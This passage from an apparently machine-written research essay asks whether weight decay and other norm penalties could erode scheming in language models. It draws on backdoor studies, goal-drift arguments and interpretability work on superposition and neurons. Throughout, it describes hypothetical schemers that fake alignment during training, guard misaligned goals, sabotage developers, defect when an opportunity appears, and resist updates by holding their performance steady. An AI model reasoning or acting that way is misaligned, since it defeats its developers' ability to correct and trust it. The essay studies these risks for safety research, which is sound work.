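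*Sleeper Agents* offers some evidence on this, though it did not test a length penalty. The models trained only on answers wrote no deceptive reasoning, but their hidden behaviours still persisted well. Deception can evidently survive without written reasoning, at least when developers deliberately train it in.

None of the proposals above came with a test on a model trained to deceive. Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn offered arguments, and the sparse models of Gao and colleagues and of Drori learned only ordinary code and simple stories. Researchers could test sparse training and Jermyn's rule fairly easily by planting a triggered behaviour in a model, applying the penalty during further training without the trigger, and comparing the result with a copy trained without the penalty. This would be a poor test of a speed penalty, because a planted behaviour needs almost no deliberation. A speed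 penalty might fail to remove it and still work against a model that has to reason its way to deception every time.

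## Whether a penalty can single out strategic reasoning that shares weights

If a schemer reasons with the circuits it uses for everything else, a weight penalty can act only on what scheming adds to those circuits. The most obvious addition is the goal, and some alignment researchers expect regularization to change it.

### Drift in a schemer's goal

Scheming is supposed to protect a model's goal from training, because the gradient has nothing to correct if the model already does everything that training rewards. In the extreme version, which Carlsmith calls "crystallization" in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a model's goals stop changing once it starts playing along with training.

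One argument from an online discussion among alignment researchers is that scheming gives no such protection. Because schemers with different goals have the same training loss, even a weak regularizer could move a schemer from one goal to another. If the network could represent staples more simply than paperclips, a schemer that wanted paperclips should slowly drift toward wanting staples.

The schemer reasons from its own goal to the conclusion that it should earn high reward, and from there to good behaviour. It might be simpler still to drop the first step and make high reward the goal itself. If so, a model that had to pretend for long enough would stop pretending. If the reward is flawed, this produces a model that wants reward, which is not the same as an aligned model. The model might also end up with two drives, one toward reward and one toward behaving as its developers intend, and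 it is hard to predict which would determine its behaviour when they conflict.

According to another informal post, good goals would drift as well. Weight decay should simplify anything it can without raising the training loss, so a perfectly aligned model might drift toward a crude proxy for what its developers want. The model could prevent this only if it noticed the problem and helped its developers freeze the right weights, which seems extremely hard.

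An aligned goal is probably better protected from drift than a schemer's, though. An aligned model's behaviour comes directly from its goal, so if the goal drifts toward a proxy, the model does worse on any training example where the two differ. A schemer behaves the same way in training whether it wants paperclips or staples, so switching between those goals wouldn't change its performance on any training example. Varied training data should therefore slow the drift of an aligned goal without affecting the drift of a schemer's.

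The intuition in the second post comes from the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, where the gradient had already built a general rule alongside the memorized answers. By contrast, if a model already behaves well because it wants paperclips, nothing comparable pushes it to develop a desire for staples, and weight decay can only shrink what is already there. The drift argument therefore requires either a second goal that is already partly present or a continuous path from one goal to the other along which behaviour never gets worse.

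### Objections to the drift argument

Several commenters in the original discussion accept that goals might drift but doubt that they would drift toward reward. Describing what training rewards could take far more weight than describing a simple misaligned goal. A model could avoid this by storing only a short pointer to a description it already has. But a fixed description of the reward is likely to be imperfect, and a schemer that works out what its developers want in each situation could earn more reward.

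The middle step in the schemer's reasoning, that it should earn high reward, may also need no weights of its own, since a model that can plan can work this out whenever it needs to. Making reward the goal would then replace one stored goal with another that might not be any smaller.

Drift might also stop once a schemer's goal was about as simple as any other, because regularization would no longer push it to change. If so, the argument is evidence that schemers would have simple goals, but little evidence about whether there will be schemers.

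The most important objection is that most goals may add very little to the penalty, because they can refer to concepts the model already has. A pretrained model represents all kinds of objects and situations because it needs them to predict text, and norm penalties do not appear to change this. If paperclips, staples and human approval are all among these concepts, the penalties for the corresponding goals could differ too little to cause much drift.

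The proponent answered that small differences add up. Suppose a model begins each of a million episodes by reasoning that it has a misaligned goal and should therefore act aligned. Even a tiny penalty on storing that goal would accumulate over so many updates, and the time spent reasoning would also count against it.

Weight decay, though, has only a small total effect at the illustrative post-training settings used earlier. With 1,000 episodes per update, a million episodes is 1,000 updates, over which an unsupported weight loses 0.01% of its size. Even with one episode per update, it would lose only about 10%. The goal also has some support, since the good behaviour depends on it. If a goal drifts noticeably during such a run, the gradient is the more likely cause, perhaps because the extra reasoning slightly lowers reward.

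### What "simple" means for a network

One participant in the discussion doubted that a penalty on weights would move a model toward goals that are simpler to describe, which is the first step of the argument. The reply was that if two models perform equally well, the weights should drift toward the simpler one. This is true only if "simpler" means having smaller weights. The reply therefore depends on what simplicity means, and Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague".

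If we measure simplicity by program length, a short program that deliberates for a long time still counts as simple. Arguments that scheming is simple often rely on this measure.

If simplicity means using few parameters, the circuits used for deliberation count too. Some critics of the case for scheming conclude that this measure favours honest models, because a model that behaves well to serve another goal needs circuits to get from that goal to the behaviour. This objection is strong if the network builds those circuits only for scheming, but much weaker if it needs them for ordinary work.

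Weight norm is a third measure, and neither of the others determines it. Two circuits with the same number of parameters can have very different norms. Singh and colleagues inferred from experiments that copying a label has a smaller norm than recalling it, which an English description of the two strategies would not show. English descriptions also would not show whether "maximize staples" is simpler than "maximize paperclips", or whether either is simpler than "be honest".

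### The marginal cost of scheming

Whether a norm penalty favours an honest model over a schemer that gives the same outputs in training depends only on how their weights differ. If both need circuits for planning and for predicting what people will do, those circuits add equally to both penalties and don't affect which model has the lower one.

Scheming adds nothing to the penalty if it uses a weight at the value ordinary tasks already need. If it uses a weight that is otherwise idle, the penalty on that weight applies in full. If it needs a slightly different value for a weight that ordinary tasks also use, the change in the penalty has to be calculated.

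At the minimum of the loss plus an L2 penalty, the pull of the ordinary loss on a useful weight exactly balances the pull of the penalty. A small shift in either direction therefore has no cost to first order. What remains is

extra cost ≈ ½ · (*h* + λ) · δ²

Here δ is the size of the shift, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *h* measures how sharply the ordinary loss rises as the weight moves from its best value. For an idle weight, *h* is zero and only the penalty contributes. If *h* is nine times as large as λ, the same shift raises the total loss ten times as much as it would in an idle weight, and nine-tenths of that increase comes from worse performance on ordinary tasks.

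So a norm penalty is decisive only for the parts of scheming that use otherwise idle weights. Where scheming interferes with useful weights, the ordinary loss provides most of the pressure against it, and would do so without a regularizer. Where scheming only runs existing circuits on different inputs, neither the loss nor the penalty has any effect on it. AdamW doesn't exactly minimize the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the numbers are only a guide, but the same three cases apply.

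The calculation also suggests that if scheming needs weights of its own, they would end up where they don't disturb anything else, because training can add them most easily there. Decay can also shrink weights most easily in those places. Varma and colleagues' Theorem D.4 assumes separate weights, so it applies at most to these additions.

### How large the addition might be

Carlsmith's upper estimate is that representing a goal takes a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or a million parameters. If each neuron has 16,000 incoming and 16,000 outgoing weights, a million parameters is about 31 neurons. The whole model would have roughly 31 million neurons if all its weights belonged to such neurons. In a footnote, he mentions other rough calculations in which the saving from a simpler goal amounts to only about 100 parameters, less than 1% of one neuron's weights.

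The small size doesn't protect these weights from decay, but an honest model presumably needs a similar addition. If it has a goal such as "do what the developers intend", it also needs weights that connect that goal to its planning. The penalty can favour honesty only by the difference between two small quantities, and this difference could have either sign.

The three parts of a schemer's machinery differ in how much they would add.

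Most of what a model needs to represent a goal is knowledge. A model whose goal is to make paperclips needs information about things like paperclips and factories, but training on text about offices and factories maintains that knowledge anyway. The model also needs a connection that makes paperclips the goal of its planning. This connection may be only a few neurons, and the gradient maintains it for as long as the schemer's good behaviour depends on it.

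The inference from the goal to good behaviour might add even less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that language models keep a privileged set of internal representations that they can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If a model does most of its deliberate reasoning through such a shared workspace, "I want paperclips, so I should do well in training" could use the same circuits as "the user wants a cheap flight, so I should check Tuesday". The two inferences differ in content, but that content is held in activations, which weight decay does not act on. The inference about training would still take up time and room in the workspace, so it could lower reward slightly.

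Carlsmith notes that if the model instead kept the conclusion in some form of memory, that memory would start to look like extra parameters and would offset some of what the model saved by having a simple goal.

The check for an opportunity and the defection vary most with the kind of schemer. The simplest kind acts exactly like a reward-seeking model until an obvious opportunity appears. It can plan the defection then, so it may need only ordinary planning with a new belief about the situation.

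A schemer that tries to undermine its developers before then has to do more. Carlsmith compares it to a spy who sabotages a project, which is harder than merely pretending to be loyal. It also has to keep its cover stories consistent, much as a murderer has to invent an alibi and remember the details, while an innocent person can simply recall the evening. Some of this may need circuits that honest work doesn't maintain, but those circuits would be active in training and the sabotage would lower reward, so the gradient could act on them. Weight decay would therefore matter less for the schemers with the most machinery to remove.

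### Superposition and interference weights

So far, sharing has meant that one computation serves several purposes. Networks may also share weights because their capacity is limited. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. This works because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely cause problems.

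If concepts overlap, so do the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in small networks that squeeze a list of concepts into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The network computes

*U* = *W*ᵀ·*W*

where *W* holds the actual weights and each entry of *U* is a virtual weight, the strength with which one concept at the input affects one concept at the output. The network only has to copy each concept to itself, so ideally every other entry would be zero.

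In one of their networks, the concepts settled at angles of 72° and 144° to each other, like five arrows of equal length pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the arrows have length 1, each concept has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. The four connections to other concepts do not serve the task. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights and say that they raise the loss or at least do not lower it.

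Weight decay can't remove these connections one at a time, because the interference is a side effect of weights that the network needs. Five arrows in two dimensions have ten adjustable numbers, which determine 25 virtual weights. Shrinking all ten numbers by 10% multiplies every virtual weight by 0.81, including the five useful ones, and the gradient then restores them all together. Rotating two arrows apart to weaken one unwanted connection brings at least one of them closer to another arrow.

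When they trained two slightly undertrained networks from different random starting points, the useful virtual weights were large in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect of by-products with no function. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to give its claims low confidence.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between words or word fragments, positions, internal features and predictions. For some of these, they measured how much removing that one weight changed the loss. The largest virtual weight from the fragment "IN" directly to the model's predictions favours "utions" as the next fragment, though "utions" never follows "IN" in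 the training text. This weight rarely affects the output, and when it does, it makes the prediction worse.

Many of the model's other connections also did little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% by about 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly useful, so training had mostly corrected the connections with large effects and left weak ones uncorrected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens.

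These findings show that a connection can be large and useless and still survive training, which contradicts part of the "use it or lose it" idea. But Turner and colleagues trained their model without weight decay, for a single pass of about 12,000 steps, and its loss was still falling at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the connections decay would have removed. Decay might even add some. If strong decay reduces the number of directions in a model's attention matrices, as Kobayashi and colleagues found, more concepts may have to share the directions that remain.

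Interference is also a poor model of scheming, because it consists of accidental connections with no overall organization, while a plan to deceive developers needs many parts that work together. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real ones, though they are not fully convinced. Still, the reason these connections survive also applies to scheming. If a hidden computation is a side effect of weights that do useful work, the gradient that maintains the useful work opposes a penalty on those weights.

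### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) challenges the view that networks pack unrelated jobs into the same neuron, using neurons from a larger model, the open Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

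Cammarata argues that much of the early evidence for superposition had other causes. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of them were. When he gave the network less room, its neurons became less specific, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated concepts.

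He explains most of the apparent mixtures in language models as growth from a single starting point. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The uses seem unrelated if you haven't seen the intermediate steps.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some combined several. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

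The weakest neurons differ from one word to the next, so a neuron that does nothing for one word may be essential for the next. The 92% figure therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are idle. The figure also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per word or word fragment fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study didn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

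If these findings hold up, they are moderately good news for removing a scheming circuit that has its own neurons. Under heavy superposition, even a dormant circuit would share weights with unrelated useful computation, so the gradient would keep restoring parts of it as a side effect. If most neurons serve a single function, a neuron that only detected chances to defect would get little of this support, and people could find it more easily.

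But a neuron with a single effect can be useful in many contexts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the prompt asks about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Suppose the training data stopped mentioning password crackers. Texts about the Bible would still maintain the neuron's outgoing weights. Only the incoming weights that respond to password crackers would lose training signal, and some of those probably also help detect other things.

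Scheming could share neurons in the same way. A neuron that helps the model notice when someone is testing it has one function, but both a schemer and an honest student of software testing would use it. Across their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is evidence against unrelated concepts sharing a neuron by accident, but it doesn't show how many different plans rely on the same neuron. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a single fact is rarely confined to one place.

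Shone and Dunlap's work on fine-tuned models bears more directly on scheming. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models with planted backdoors, models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that picked up another model's biases from unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If unwanted behaviours mostly form by reconnecting existing parts, the new weights specific to those behaviours may be few and small.

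They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. These methods targeted that knowledge specifically. A general penalty such as weight decay seems unlikely to do better against knowledge that the model also uses for other tasks.

### Conditions for removal and survival

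A norm penalty is most likely to work against scheming that sits in its own module. Decay could shrink a module for carrying out a defection, since it would be idle in training, but a module for the goal would be in use whenever the model decided how to behave. The original discussion of goal drift mentions modularity as a reason goals might not drift, and suggests that this could explain why people who pretend for a long time don't always come to mean it.

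Weight decay is also more likely to remove strategic reasoning if training builds a more direct route to the same behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves the work and the other to earn money for paperclips. He would bet on the first to stack better, because someone who enjoys the task has tastes and habits that suit it, while the other has to keep reasoning back from a distant reward. If the same is true of models, training would gradually give a schemer direct habits of doing the task well. Once those habits alone produced the good behaviour, the gradient would stop supporting the misaligned goal, and decay could start to erode it. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight, partly because people often work very well for purely instrumental reasons.

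After that, the effect of weight decay depends on how much training remains. If scheming forms during post-training, decay at the usual settings would have almost no time to act.

Scheming is most likely to survive weight decay if its goal refers to concepts the model needs anyway and its reasoning uses general planning circuits. The few weights specific to scheming would then need only a small, consistent gradient to offset decay, and that gradient could come from the good behaviour they help produce. Scheming is also more likely to survive if no honest route to that behaviour forms, or if the honest route has a larger norm. A model might also deliberately resist updates, for example by keeping its performance close to the level expected in training so that the updates stay small, but it is unclear whether any model could do this reliably.
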